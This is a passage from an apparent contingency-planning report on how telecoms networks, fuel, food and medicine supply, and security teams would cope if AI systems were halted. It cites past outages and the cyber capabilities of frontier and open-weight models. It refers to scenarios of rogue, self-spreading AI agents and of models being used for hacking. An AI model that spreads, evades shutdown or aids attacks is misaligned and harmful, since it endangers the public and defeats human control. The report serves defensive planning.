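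| 4 | Software notices, analyses, decides and acts on selected tasks, and people help set the goal | The whole task, unless staff can still do it |
| 5 | Software does all five jobs everywhere | Day-to-day running of the network |

Operators often announce that they have reached Level 4 autonomy without saying that it covers only selected tasks. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that TM Forum awards Level 4 for a particular job, and the rest of the network may be far behind. Australia's NBN Co earned it in June 2026 for managing a weather condition that bends radio signals and weakens wireless broadband. An AI agent predicts the problem, finds the cause, applies a fix and can reverse it if necessary. People still handle cases outside the standard procedure.

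By June, TM Forum had awarded 40 of these validations to 17 operators. It places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 overall. In its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. But Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* also cites an Accenture study that found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1.

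Those results are hard to reconcile, partly because operators rate themselves. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes TM Forum's scoring tool as a self-assessment, and TM Forum itself found the criteria too subjective. An executive at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, said that one extremely large North American carrier privately puts itself between Levels 1 and 2, according to Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026). Better evidence may come from China, where TM Forum (2026) has arranged for a government think-tank to test live networks rather than rely only on operators' documents.

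Repair times are more useful than autonomy levels for planning an AI shutdown. China Mobile credits its Level 4 operations centres with cutting average repair time by 30% and back-office maintenance staff by more than 30%. These are the company's own figures, and TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* presents the project as an award winner. In a trial in eastern Indonesia, the operator Telkomsel cut repair time by only 6% and the amount of wireless traffic lost by 12.6%. If losing the AI simply reversed these gains, repairs would take about 43% longer at China Mobile and 6% longer at Telkomsel. Customers would notice the slower repairs at China Mobile, but neither delay would bring down a network.

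### The first hours and the following weeks

A router forwards data by looking up the destination in a table. Routers update these tables by exchanging information under fixed rules, which usually let them reroute traffic around a broken cable within seconds or minutes. A mobile phone mast keeps using its last settings until something changes them. So on an ordinary day, most customers would notice nothing in the first few hours after the AI stopped.

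Sleeping equipment could be an exception. If the halt comes at 3 a.m. and only the AI can wake a city's spare radio equipment, the network will still be at night-time capacity when the morning rush begins. A timer in each mast that wakes its equipment at 6 a.m. would prevent this, but would use some extra electricity.

The halt could also cause a surge in calls, as people phone relatives, employers and companies whose chatbots have stopped working. The network would still limit congestion by fixed rules, mostly by refusing some calls. Without AI, engineers would be slower to move capacity to the busiest places.

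Running a mobile network without AI would be harder during a storm. During a US winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, its technology chief told an industry conference. If each adjustment took an engineer two minutes, 50 engineers would need 20 hours. Halting the AI during the storm would also leave the antennas in their emergency positions. Someone would have to restore the normal settings when the power came back, because some masts would still be covering areas that their neighbours could serve again.

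Over days and weeks, the number of repair staff matters more than the quality of the tuning. Suppose a network has 500 faults a day, which its staff could just keep up with before the company adopted AI and cut their number by 30%. If the AI is halted, the remaining staff can repair 350 faults a day by the old methods, so the backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 2,100 after two weeks. Most of these faults won't cut anyone off at first, because networks have spare routes and equipment. But each unrepaired fault uses up some of that spare capacity, and eventually a single broken cable can cut off a town.

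Some operators are cutting staff now. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that Vodafone Germany plans to cut about 2,300 roles over two financial years while it expands its use of AI, including for analysing network disruptions. The company is also merging sales with customer service, so it is unclear how many of the lost roles will be in network engineering. An analyst told Fierce Network that 20 engineers could run a nationwide network within about three years. With 40-hour weeks, fewer than five would be on duty at any time, and they might run the network well with AI but be unable to run it without AI.

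The danger grows again when AI writes the live configuration, the settings that control each router and mast. Blue Planet's product chief says automation can now generate these settings. If a halt interrupts a change, part of the network may have the new settings and part the old. Engineers must then decide which changes to undo in settings that none of them wrote. Operators can prepare by keeping an offline copy of the last working configuration that people checked. They should also block new AI-written changes before switching off the AI, if they have even ten minutes to do so.

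### When the repair crew loses its phones

Facebook in 2021, Rogers in 2022 and Optus in 2025 all broke their own networks during routine maintenance. These outages show how long repairs took when engineers had lost their usual tools or failed to notice the fault. None involved withdrawing AI, so planners can't use them to estimate how often halting it would cause a failure.

Facebook's outage on October 4, 2021 lasted about six hours and also took down WhatsApp and Instagram. A post on NANOG (2021), a mailing list for network engineers, quotes the company's explanation. Engineers had meant to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins Facebook's data centres, but their command "unintentionally took down all the connections in our backbone network". Facebook's DNS servers, which let other computers find its sites by name, then disconnected themselves from the internet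 because they could no longer reach the data centres. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compares the effect to someone pulling the cables from all the data centres at once.

The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that Facebook's engineers would have used to investigate. Facebook had an out-of-band network, a separate network for managing equipment when the main one is down, but that failed too, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres, where tight physical security slowed them down. Phone networks still carried emergency calls, but people who relied on WhatsApp to reach a relative or a local clinic had to find another way.

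Rogers's failure was much more dangerous because Rogers is a phone company. On July 8, 2022, more than 12 million Canadian customers lost service, and Rogers took 26 hours to restore everything. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that staff had deleted a filter while tidying up router settings. Without it, routing information flooded the core routers, which had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but after its earlier phases went well, an algorithm downgraded this phase to low risk, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory.

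The network for managing Rogers' equipment ran on the core network that had crashed, so engineers couldn't log in remotely and had to travel to the routers. They couldn't easily phone each other because their mobiles used Rogers, so the company sent out SIM cards from rival networks. Staff had also made several changes that night and, without the routers' error logs, didn't know which one to reverse. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, more than half the outage.

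Many Rogers customers couldn't reach 9-1-1. A phone that has lost its own network can often use another company's for an emergency call, but Rogers' masts kept transmitting after its core network failed, so many phones stayed on Rogers. Some calls got through on its older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones found another network. Public emergency alerts didn't reach Rogers' mobile customers, and the company that distributes the alerts learned of the outage from the news.

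During its outage, Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks and more than six and a half to notify the regulator. The affected customers included energy companies, hospitals and all three levels of government. A government that sent a halt order on the morning of the outage could have waited hours to learn why nobody answered.

Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, had a failure that was easier to miss when an upgrade to a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, went wrong in the early hours of September 18, 2025. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions and that Nokia chose the wrong method, which shut down equipment without redirecting the calls. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists further mistakes from Kerry Schott's independent review, such as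 engineers skipping the meetings meant to assess the work.

During the Optus outage, most ordinary calls still connected by another route, so the network appeared to be working. But over almost 14 hours, about 75% of the more than 600 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, though that count later changed. The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that Optus and Nokia took about 13 hours to notice the problem, after giving early alerts only cursory attention. As at Rogers, phones failed to switch to other networks for emergency calls, and Schott warned that this could be an industry-wide problem, according to TelSoc.

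During a halt, a phone company might lose the AI that would have spotted a pattern of failed emergency calls. Its staff could instead arrange hourly test calls with emergency centres, from several regions and types of phone. Traffic graphs wouldn't be enough, because roughly 450 failed calls are hard to see on a network that carries millions.

### Switching off the internet

In a more extreme emergency, a government might consider disabling the network on purpose. Vermeer (2025) concludes in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* that shutting down the internet could make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and would probably not be fully effective. It also wouldn't remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise removing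 it without the internet.

Shutting down the internet to halt an AI creates a circular dependence even if no AI runs the network. Halting the AI requires reaching thousands of people, and the shutdown removes many of the channels for doing so. Ordinary phones might not fill the gap, since phone calls now often travel over the same fibre and routers as internet traffic. Disconnecting one data centre does far less damage, so an internet shutdown makes sense only if the AI has spread too widely for that to work and the responders already have another way to talk.

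Officials may not think in time about how to keep communications working without AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a RAND crisis exercise they ran with four different groups, 50 people in all. The participants, who included current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

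All four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. Participants in only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecoms, and that the government would need a trusted channel outside them. The exercise lasted two hours and recorded opinions, so it can't establish how likely such a compromise is. But it suggests that experienced people can draw up an ambitious response without considering which communication channels they will use.

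Participants in every group also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of machines such as robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls. They wanted to know which systems to switch off and how to work with the companies that owned them. Each group saw a need to cooperate with China against a rogue AI and suggested setting up a back channel in advance. A list of tested phone numbers for companies and foreign governments, kept on paper, would be an easy first step.

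### Other ways to get a message through

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail with the main network. Arrangements differ between countries and companies, but these are the usual overlaps:

| Backup | Shared power | Shared fibre | Shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band network | Often the same building supply | Often, unless it uses another company's cable | Little, if the operator has separated it properly |
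| Priority telephone service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dedicated emergency network | Often, where it uses commercial masts | Often | Sometimes has its own core |
| Satellite | Ground stations and terminals need local power | Ground stations usually need fibre | Separate from the phone company's |
| High-frequency radio | Needs only its own battery or generator | None | None for a basic voice call |

An out-of-band network is the most useful backup for engineers because it lets them repair equipment remotely. Xona Partners recommends separating it physically and logically from the network that carries customers' data, and adding backup links from another company. Rogers has since done both. The other company's cable may still run through the same trench as the operator's own, so the operator should ask for a map of the route. The operator can also test this backup by blocking the main network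 at one site and trying to log in.

Priority telephone service puts authorised callers at the front of the queue when a network is crowded. In the US, officials and staff at essential companies can sign up for codes that do this on landlines and mobiles. The service costs very little and would help during the surge in calls after a halt, but it would have been useless on Rogers' network during its outage. AI companies and data centre operators should sign up their night-shift managers as well as their executives beforehand.

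Police, fire and ambulance crews have dedicated emergency networks, some of which are separate radio systems with their own masts. The US network, FirstNet, has its own core network but relies heavily on the phone company AT&T's masts. When a configuration error took down AT&T's mobile network in February 2024, FirstNet users lost service too, though AT&T restored them before its other customers. Masts that emergency crews share with the public could also lose their AI tuning if AI were shut down, and their generators would still need diesel deliveries.

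Satellites avoid most local damage, and Xona Partners suggests them as backup links for remote sites, but they still depend on a company's ground equipment and software. In July 2025, a failure in Starlink's internal software cut off its users around the world for about two and a half hours. A satellite phone works well alongside a SIM card from a rival mobile network, because one fault is unlikely to disable both. Staff need to have them before an outage, with charged batteries and the right numbers stored.

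High-frequency radio shares the least infrastructure with other communications systems. Its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres with no mast, cable or satellite in between. The US government already coordinates a network of these stations, called SHARES, for emergencies. Reception varies with the time of day and solar activity, and the stations need trained operators.

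A halt order is short enough for this kind of radio. A 300-character message is 2,400 bits, so a slow link of 300 bits per second can send it in eight seconds, and every listening station receives it at once. Collecting the answers takes longer. If 100 sites confirm one at a time and each takes a minute, the last one finishes after an hour and 40 minutes, and dealing with any site that reports a problem adds to that. Radio therefore suits the order, while satellite or rival mobile networks can handle the detailed work that follows. Anyone can listen to an ordinary radio broadcast or fake one, so each site also needs a code that proves the order is genuine.

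### Emergency call centres

Even if every emergency call reaches a call centre, someone has to answer it. Call centres have begun to use AI to transcribe and translate calls, summarise them for dispatchers and answer their non-emergency lines. Some have tried software that checks calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, published in 2021, its alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests, so losing that tool would probably do little harm.

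Losing translation could matter more, because a caller may not be able to give an address in the dispatcher's language. Human interpreters can take over by phone if the centre still has a contract with them and they can handle calls from many centres at once.

The non-emergency lines could cause the biggest problem. Suppose an emergency call centre gets 1,000 calls a day and AI answers 300 of them, mostly about noise, parking and lost property. Without the AI, staff have to answer 1,000 calls instead of 700, an increase of 43%, plus any calls prompted by the halt itself. The centre can play a recorded message on the non-emergency line so that staff can answer emergency calls. If both lines use the same phone system, the centre should check that the recording still plays when the AI is off.

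## Keeping fuel, food and medicine moving

Emergency call centres, phone masts, hospitals and grid control rooms that lose mains power can keep working only as long as someone brings them diesel. The crews who carry out a halt also need food and fuel for their vans. By 2026, large retailers and freight companies were using AI in much of their work moving goods, though mostly to predict and advise. Past failures suggest that goods would keep moving without it, but with more delay and waste. The greater danger is that people start stockpiling just as every company switches to manual work.

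### From forecast to delivery

A supermarket chain has to predict tomorrow's sales and use that prediction to send lorries to the right shops. Only some of the steps involve AI.

| Step | Usual method | What a halt could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales | Statistics and, increasingly, machine learning | The forecast, if the halt covers all machine learning |
| Decide how much to order | Fixed formula | Nothing directly, but the formula needs a forecast |
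| Store and load goods | Record-keeping and fixed rules, with machine learning in some robots and cameras | Some robots and quality checks |
| Plan lorry rounds | Conventional optimisation, sometimes with learned travel times | Accurate travel times |
| Deliver and confirm | Drivers, phone calls and record-keeping, with AI agents at some freight companies | Agents that book and track lorries |

The ordering formula is simple:

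order = expected sales + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock on its way

A shop has 300 packs of pasta and is waiting for 100 more. If it expects to sell 400 before the following delivery and wants 200 to spare, it orders another 200. Software that does this sum isn't AI, but the sales forecast of 400 may come from a machine learning model. Without the model, somebody has to supply the forecast, and last week's sales are the obvious choice.

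### How much companies have automated

In a February 2026 survey by the trade group FMI, 68% of food retailers used AI, up from 47% a year earlier, and 59% used generative AI, according to Grocery Dive. The survey covered only 70 retailers and wholesalers, and its figures don't separate AI used to order milk from AI used to write advertisements.

How much companies let AI decide is a better guide. The Shelby Report (2026), a grocery trade publication, covers a January survey of 514 retail, manufacturing and supply chain leaders by RELEX, which sells planning software. Of those surveyed, 54% wanted AI to make recommendations and people to make the final decision, and only 10% would trust AI to decide entirely on its own. RELEX had an interest in finding enthusiasm for AI, which makes the 10% figure more convincing.

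Walmart automates some responses to supply problems and has staff carry out others. Walmart (2025) described a system that detects when stock is in the wrong place and automatically redirects it. CFO Dive (2026) quoted Walmart's head of supply chain technology as saying that software comes up with actions after a disruption and staff carry them out. Walmart also has access to the popular large language models, but that doesn't show that its deliveries depend on one.

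Grocers seem to be at an earlier stage with agents. Wells (2026) reports in *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* that experts were advising grocers to prepare for agent-run operations while using AI to fix more immediate problems. One recent tool helps warehouse workers at the US chain Albertsons judge whether strawberries are good enough to sell. If a halt removed the tool, workers could go back to judging the fruit themselves.

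C.H. Robinson, a US company that finds lorries for other companies' goods, is the clearest case of reliance on hosted general models. In March, C.H. Robinson (2026) said it had hundreds of AI agents handling prices, orders, appointments and tracking, and that they process an order in 90 seconds and make appointments at 42,000 locations. The company built its email tools with OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, *C.H. Robinson overcomes decades-old barriers to automate the logistics industry*, 2024). If those tools still run on hosted models, a halt on frontier models would stop them from working.

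The company's figures give a rough idea of how much work staff would have to take back. Its chief executive said in McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption* that the order agent saves 600 hours a day. Agents that chase missed pickups save another 350. Replacing both would take about 120 people working eight-hour shifts. A company with thousands of employees could probably find that many, if they still knew the work, but it would have many other agents to replace. Customers would also go back to waiting hours for a price instead of 32 seconds.

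None of these companies specialises in delivering diesel to generators. Planners still have to ask the local fuel distributor how it plans its rounds.

### How long stocks last

Stock gives people time to fix a broken supply chain. Days of cover measure how much:

days of cover = stock / daily use

This is the endurance time of a shelf or tank if deliveries stop. If deliveries continue but fall short of demand, the stock lasts longer:

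days until empty = stock / (daily use − daily deliveries)

Suppose a halt removes the forecasts and suppliers simply repeat last week's quantities. These three examples use invented numbers.

| | Stock | Ordinary daily use | Days of cover | Daily use in the emergency | Daily deliveries, as last week | Days until empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta in a supermarket | 600 packs | 200 | 3 | 400 | 200 | 3 |
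| A sedative in a hospital | 840 vials | 120 | 7 | 150 | 120 | 28 |
| Diesel for a control centre's generator | 9,000 litres | 10, for tests | 900 | 3,000 | 10 | 3 |

Customers are stockpiling pasta, so demand has doubled. The shelf is empty after three days, and from then on the shop can sell only the 200 packs that arrive each day. By the end of the week it has sold 2,000 packs, 600 more than usual.

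The next mistake would be to order another 2,000 packs. Households now have 600 spare packs, so they may buy only 800 that week, leaving the shop with 1,200, twice its usual stock. Supply chain managers call this kind of swing the bullwhip effect, because it tends to grow as each company passes its orders to the next. Too much pasta does little harm, but a shop that over-ordered chicken would have to throw some away. It is safer to repeat the orders from an ordinary week and limit how much each customer can buy.

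The hospital does much better. Its use of the sedative has risen by a quarter, but its stock can last four weeks if deliveries continue at last week's level. Without deliveries, it would run out in less than six days. A standing order, which tells the wholesaler to keep sending the same amount, helps this hospital far more than a good forecast. But if every hospital doubles its order as a precaution, they could empty the wholesaler's shelves even though patients need only slightly more. The wholesaler can prevent this by limiting each hospital to a little above its normal use.

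A standing order does not work for the generator, which normally burns only a few litres in tests. Last week's delivery was therefore almost nothing, and repeating it during a blackout would leave the control centre without power on the fourth day. Somebody has to tell the distributor that the generator is running. Planners should also calculate how long the fuel will last from what the generator burns under load, because dividing the stock by ordinary use gives 900 days when a blackout would use it up in three.

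### Getting diesel to the right tanks

The simplest way to dispatch tankers manually is to send them first to the essential sites with the fewest hours of fuel left. This needs only a list and a way to learn the fuel levels, but it may take more drivers. Suppose a distributor must visit 2,000 phone masts every three days, or about 667 a day. If each driver makes 12 stops a day, it needs 56 drivers. If manual planning makes routes longer and each driver makes only 10 stops, it needs 67. A distributor that couldn't find the extra 11 drivers could skip masts whose neighbours cover the same area.

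AI data centres could take far more diesel than all of those masts. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 300 MW data centre running on backup power would use about 1.8 million litres a day. That would fill 60 large road tankers and is 600 times what the control centre needs. The data centre's operator may also have a contract for quick refuelling. A halt order should therefore also go to fuel distributors and name the sites they must not refuel. This would save diesel for hospitals and limit how long a data centre could keep computing after losing its grid supply.

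### Four companies that lost their systems

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the eastern United States, and in May 2021 it was supplying about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. On May 7, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, hit the company's office systems. A supervisor stopped the pipeline in case the malware spread to its controls, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The company began restarting the pipeline five days later, which took several more days.

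Colonial ran some sections manually. The US Department of Transportation counts this as a success and says the pipeline moved nearly a million barrels that way within days. That is about 42 million gallons, or roughly ten hours of the pipeline's normal flow of 100 million gallons a day. The chief executive told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to run the pipeline manually had been retiring. The company decided paying the hackers would be quicker. It paid about $4.4 million, most of which investigators later recovered, according to Fox Business' *Colonial Pipeline CEO Joseph Blount testifies after cyberattack*.

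Drivers made the shortage much worse. About 70% of petrol stations in North Carolina had no fuel at one point, and BOE Report (2021) noted that panic buying emptied stations even where wholesale deliveries were normal. At the peak, more than 16,000 of the country's roughly 150,000 stations were empty, according to Hart Energy. OPIS (2021), a fuel data company, calculated that national sales rose 8.5% in a week, though the panic was mainly regional. A driver who fills a half-full 60-litre tank takes 30 litres at once, which is more than a week's fuel for someone who uses four litres a day. Stations can't supply that much to everyone in a few days, even if every delivery arrives on time.

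A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in 2024 kept some patients from getting medicines that pharmacies had in stock. The company, part of UnitedHealth, passes insurance claims between American pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. When it disconnected its systems after the February 21 attack, many pharmacies could no longer check what a patient's insurance would pay, so some patients had to pay the full price or wait. Military pharmacies switched to manual procedures, and other healthcare providers sent paper claims or moved to rival processors.

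Most pharmacy claims were being processed again after about two weeks, but other medical claims took much longer. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care. UnitedHealth estimated its own cost at about $3.1 billion in 2024, and it lent billions more to providers that had stopped receiving payments. A planner who considers only lorry deliveries would miss this kind of failure. Insurers could promise in advance that, during a halt, they will pay for a few days' supply of any essential medicine and check the claims later.

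Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer, gives the best evidence on ordering food without the usual software. After a cyberattack in April 2025, it disconnected its warehouse systems, and staff took over forecasting, ordering and restocking. M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that online clothing sales stopped from late April to early June and that click-and-collect returned only in August. Some shelves emptied, according to Food Manufacture's *M&S profits hit hard* (2025), but the shops stayed open and food sales for the half-year rose 7.8%.

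M&S's profit margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, largely because allocating stock by hand left shops with more food to discount or throw away. Food sales over the six months were about £4.5 billion, so the lower margin reduced profit by roughly £140 million. Separately, M&S booked £101.6 million in costs related to the attack and received £100 million from insurers. It had finished rolling out a new food forecasting and ordering system only in the previous financial year, so some staff probably remembered the old way of working. A company that has used such a system for ten years might do worse.

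UNFI, an American wholesaler whose customers include Whole Foods, discovered an intrusion on June 5, 2025, took systems offline and began relying on manual processes. UNFI (2025) said that most of its distribution centres were shipping again by June 13. Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) reports that online ordering returned on June 16 and operations were close to normal by June 26, though several grocers said they didn't get their previous level of service until July. UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that extra labour, spoilage and other inefficiencies from the manual work cost about $20 million more.

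### When every company loses AI at once

All four companies lost far more than AI. Their staff had to work without some of the systems that recorded orders, stock or claims, and didn't know which computers they could trust. A halt to AI could leave all those records intact. In that case, a wholesaler in UNFI's position would still receive electronic orders and know what was in its warehouse, and might lose only the forecast, which is a much smaller problem for a single company.

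But each of the four could also rely on other companies that were working normally. Tankers, ships and trains carried some of the fuel that Colonial couldn't. M&S's customers could buy dinner at another supermarket, and some of Change Healthcare's customers could send claims through a competitor. In a national halt, the other supermarkets would lose their forecasts too. If five distributors each plan to hire the same 50 spare drivers from one agency, each plan looks sound on its own, but the distributors will be 200 drivers short in total.

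The panic would probably also spread further. A pipeline closure made people in one region buy petrol, but news of an AI emergency could lead people across the country to buy petrol, food and medicine on the same afternoon. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to have a plan for losing their AI tools. Suppliers of essential goods should assume in their plans that competitors have lost their tools too and that demand has jumped.

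### What can replace the software

Standing orders work for goods that people use steadily, and staff can prepare them months ahead. A supermarket chain with 500 shops and 20,000 products has ten million order quantities, too many to set by hand. The chain could save its orders from an ordinary week each season and load them when the forecasts stop. If it also cut the range to 500 essential products, each shop's manager would have only 500 quantities to watch and correct.

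Telephone dispatch suits fuel and urgent medicines because there are fewer deliveries and each one matters more. A dispatcher who arranges 12 loads an hour can manage about 100 in a shift. The phones have to work, and a person has to answer them. If the warehouse uses an AI agent to take its calls, the dispatcher needs the number of somebody on the loading dock.

Paper records protect against losing ordinary computers, which might share a data centre with AI. A fuel distributor can print its customers' addresses, contacts, tank sizes and fuel levels every night. The fuel levels will be wrong within a day, so drivers should write down the levels they find and report them when they return. This is practical for a few hundred sites but unworkable for a supermarket's full range of products.

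When supplies run short, governments can decide who gets them first. During the Colonial shutdown, US officials waived safety and environmental rules to speed up fuel deliveries by road, rail and sea, as Fortune (2021) reported. They also let some refiners use ships that the law normally bars from carrying fuel between American ports. Officials can allocate diesel and a short list of medicines, but they rarely know what is in each tank or pharmacy. They would need companies to report their stocks every day, and they shouldn't try to decide how much bread each shop gets.

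Larger stocks are the most dependable fallback because nobody has to do anything on the day of a shutdown. A second 9,000-litre tank would double the control centre's fuel supply from three days to six. But larger stocks cost more and don't keep indefinitely. Stored diesel needs testing and treatment, medicines expire, and fresh food lasts only a few days. The extra stock should go first to the sites that would run out soonest.

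### Early signs of failure

Averages can look healthy while particular places run out, so somebody should check individual sites at least once a day. Several signs appear before the shelves or tanks are empty:

- A site's stock is falling faster than planned. Staff should recalculate the days until empty from today's use, not last month's.
- A shop has sent exactly the same order for several days while its sales are changing. Its software may be using an old forecast.
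- Hospitals are ordering much more of a medicine without treating more patients, which suggests stockpiling.
- Suppliers are delivering a shrinking share of each order.
- Some shops are throwing food away while others have gaps on the shelves. There is enough food, but it is going to the wrong places.
- Tankers are waiting at the depot, or coming back with fuel still on board. The problem is dispatch, and buying more diesel won't solve it.
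- Pharmacies are turning patients away with the medicine in stock, because they can't confirm payment.
- A generator site has stopped reporting its fuel level. It may have lost its phone line or run out of diesel, and a dispatcher who can't tell which should send a tanker.

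## Defending networks while defensive AI is off

A generator site might also stop reporting its fuel level because somebody has broken into its computers. Security teams increasingly use AI to catch break-ins, and a halt could take some of that AI away during an emergency. If the halt covered only hosted frontier models, most of the automatic protection on individual computers would keep working. But the people who read alerts and repair software would work more slowly, while attackers would still have any models they had already downloaded.

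### What AI does for a security team

| Job | Usual tool | If hosted frontier models stop | If all machine learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot unusual behaviour | Narrow models on each computer or the vendor's servers | Little changes | Fixed rules and lists of known threats remain |
| Sort alerts | Narrow models and, increasingly, language models | Staff sort more alerts themselves | Staff and fixed rules sort all of them |
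| Find and fix software flaws | People, older testing tools and frontier models | Work slows down | Work slows down further |
| Isolate infected machines | Fixed rules, sometimes triggered by a narrow model | Little changes | Only the fixed triggers work |

A narrow detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual. If an employee's account usually opens 50 files a day and one night opens 5,000, the detector raises an alert. It can do this on the employee's laptop without a frontier model. But many vendors also analyse data on their own cloud servers, so a halt on AI data centres could weaken a detector even if a halt on frontier models would not.

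A security team could notice the loss of AI soonest when sorting alerts. Suppose a company gets 4,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. A hosted model closes 3,600 alerts as harmless and passes on 400, including 19 of the real attacks. The company's nine analysts can each read 48 alerts a day, or 432 in total, so they see all 19. Without the model, the company would need 84 analysts to read every alert. If the nine analysts picked alerts at random, they would find about two of the 20 attacks. They would do better to start with alerts about the most important machines, which requires only a list of those machines.

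Isolating a compromised computer has to be fast, but it doesn't require AI. A fixed rule can cut a computer off the network within seconds of a warning sign. The rule will sometimes cut off a healthy computer, and during a halt that could be the laptop of the engineer who is shutting down the AI. A person should confirm before the rule isolates any computer on the control path.

Frontier models have helped defenders most visibly by finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that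 Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. Pausing this work for two weeks would leave some flaws in place for longer. The pause would be worse for a company that had just received a list of several hundred flaws and was counting on the same model to write the fixes.

### One defensive product fails everywhere

Many organisations buy the same security products, so one vendor's mistake can affect all of them at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the sensor that detects intruders on its customers' Windows computers. The update contained patterns of suspicious behaviour, not a trained model. It made the sensor look for a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20. Because the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

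CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many crashed every time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines' chief executive said its staff had reset 40,000 servers by hand. At 15 minutes each, that would be 10,000 hours of work, or a 40-hour week for 250 people.

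Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals, banks and some American 911 centres also lost the use of computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

Switching off a hosted model should do much less damage than the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, because a detector that loses its connection to a model doesn't normally crash the computer. The provider can also restore the model centrally, without sending technicians to millions of machines. But a halt on hosted frontier models would affect every security vendor that relies on one, for as long as officials kept it in force, whereas organisations that used a rival's sensor in 2024 were fine.

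### Would a halt favour attackers?

Security leaders raised this worry in June 2026, after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which called it dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders without good reason while adversaries were advancing. The head of Nozomi Networks, a security company, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not".

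Applied to a wider halt, the argument has four premises:

1. A halt stops AI only for people who obey it.
2. Attackers have capable models under their own control.
3. Defenders rely on the AI that the halt removes.
4. Attacks increase when defenders are distracted.

If all four are true, the halt gives attackers a period in which networks are unusually easy to break into.

A halt mainly restricts those who obey it, but a provider that switches off a hosted model also takes it away from criminals who use it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on models whose developers can watch and block them. An attacker who runs a private copy of a model on rented servers could still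 lose it in a halt on AI data centres, if the servers are in a country that takes part.

**Attackers have their own models.** The evidence for this is strong. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

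AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot had tried to limit misuse by cutting hacking material from the training data.

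These models can attack real software too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe testing GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI. They report that it compromised all six Firefox versions released between mid-September and late October, for about $1,000 of computing each. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 setting up and testing their Firefox experiments, and similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed.

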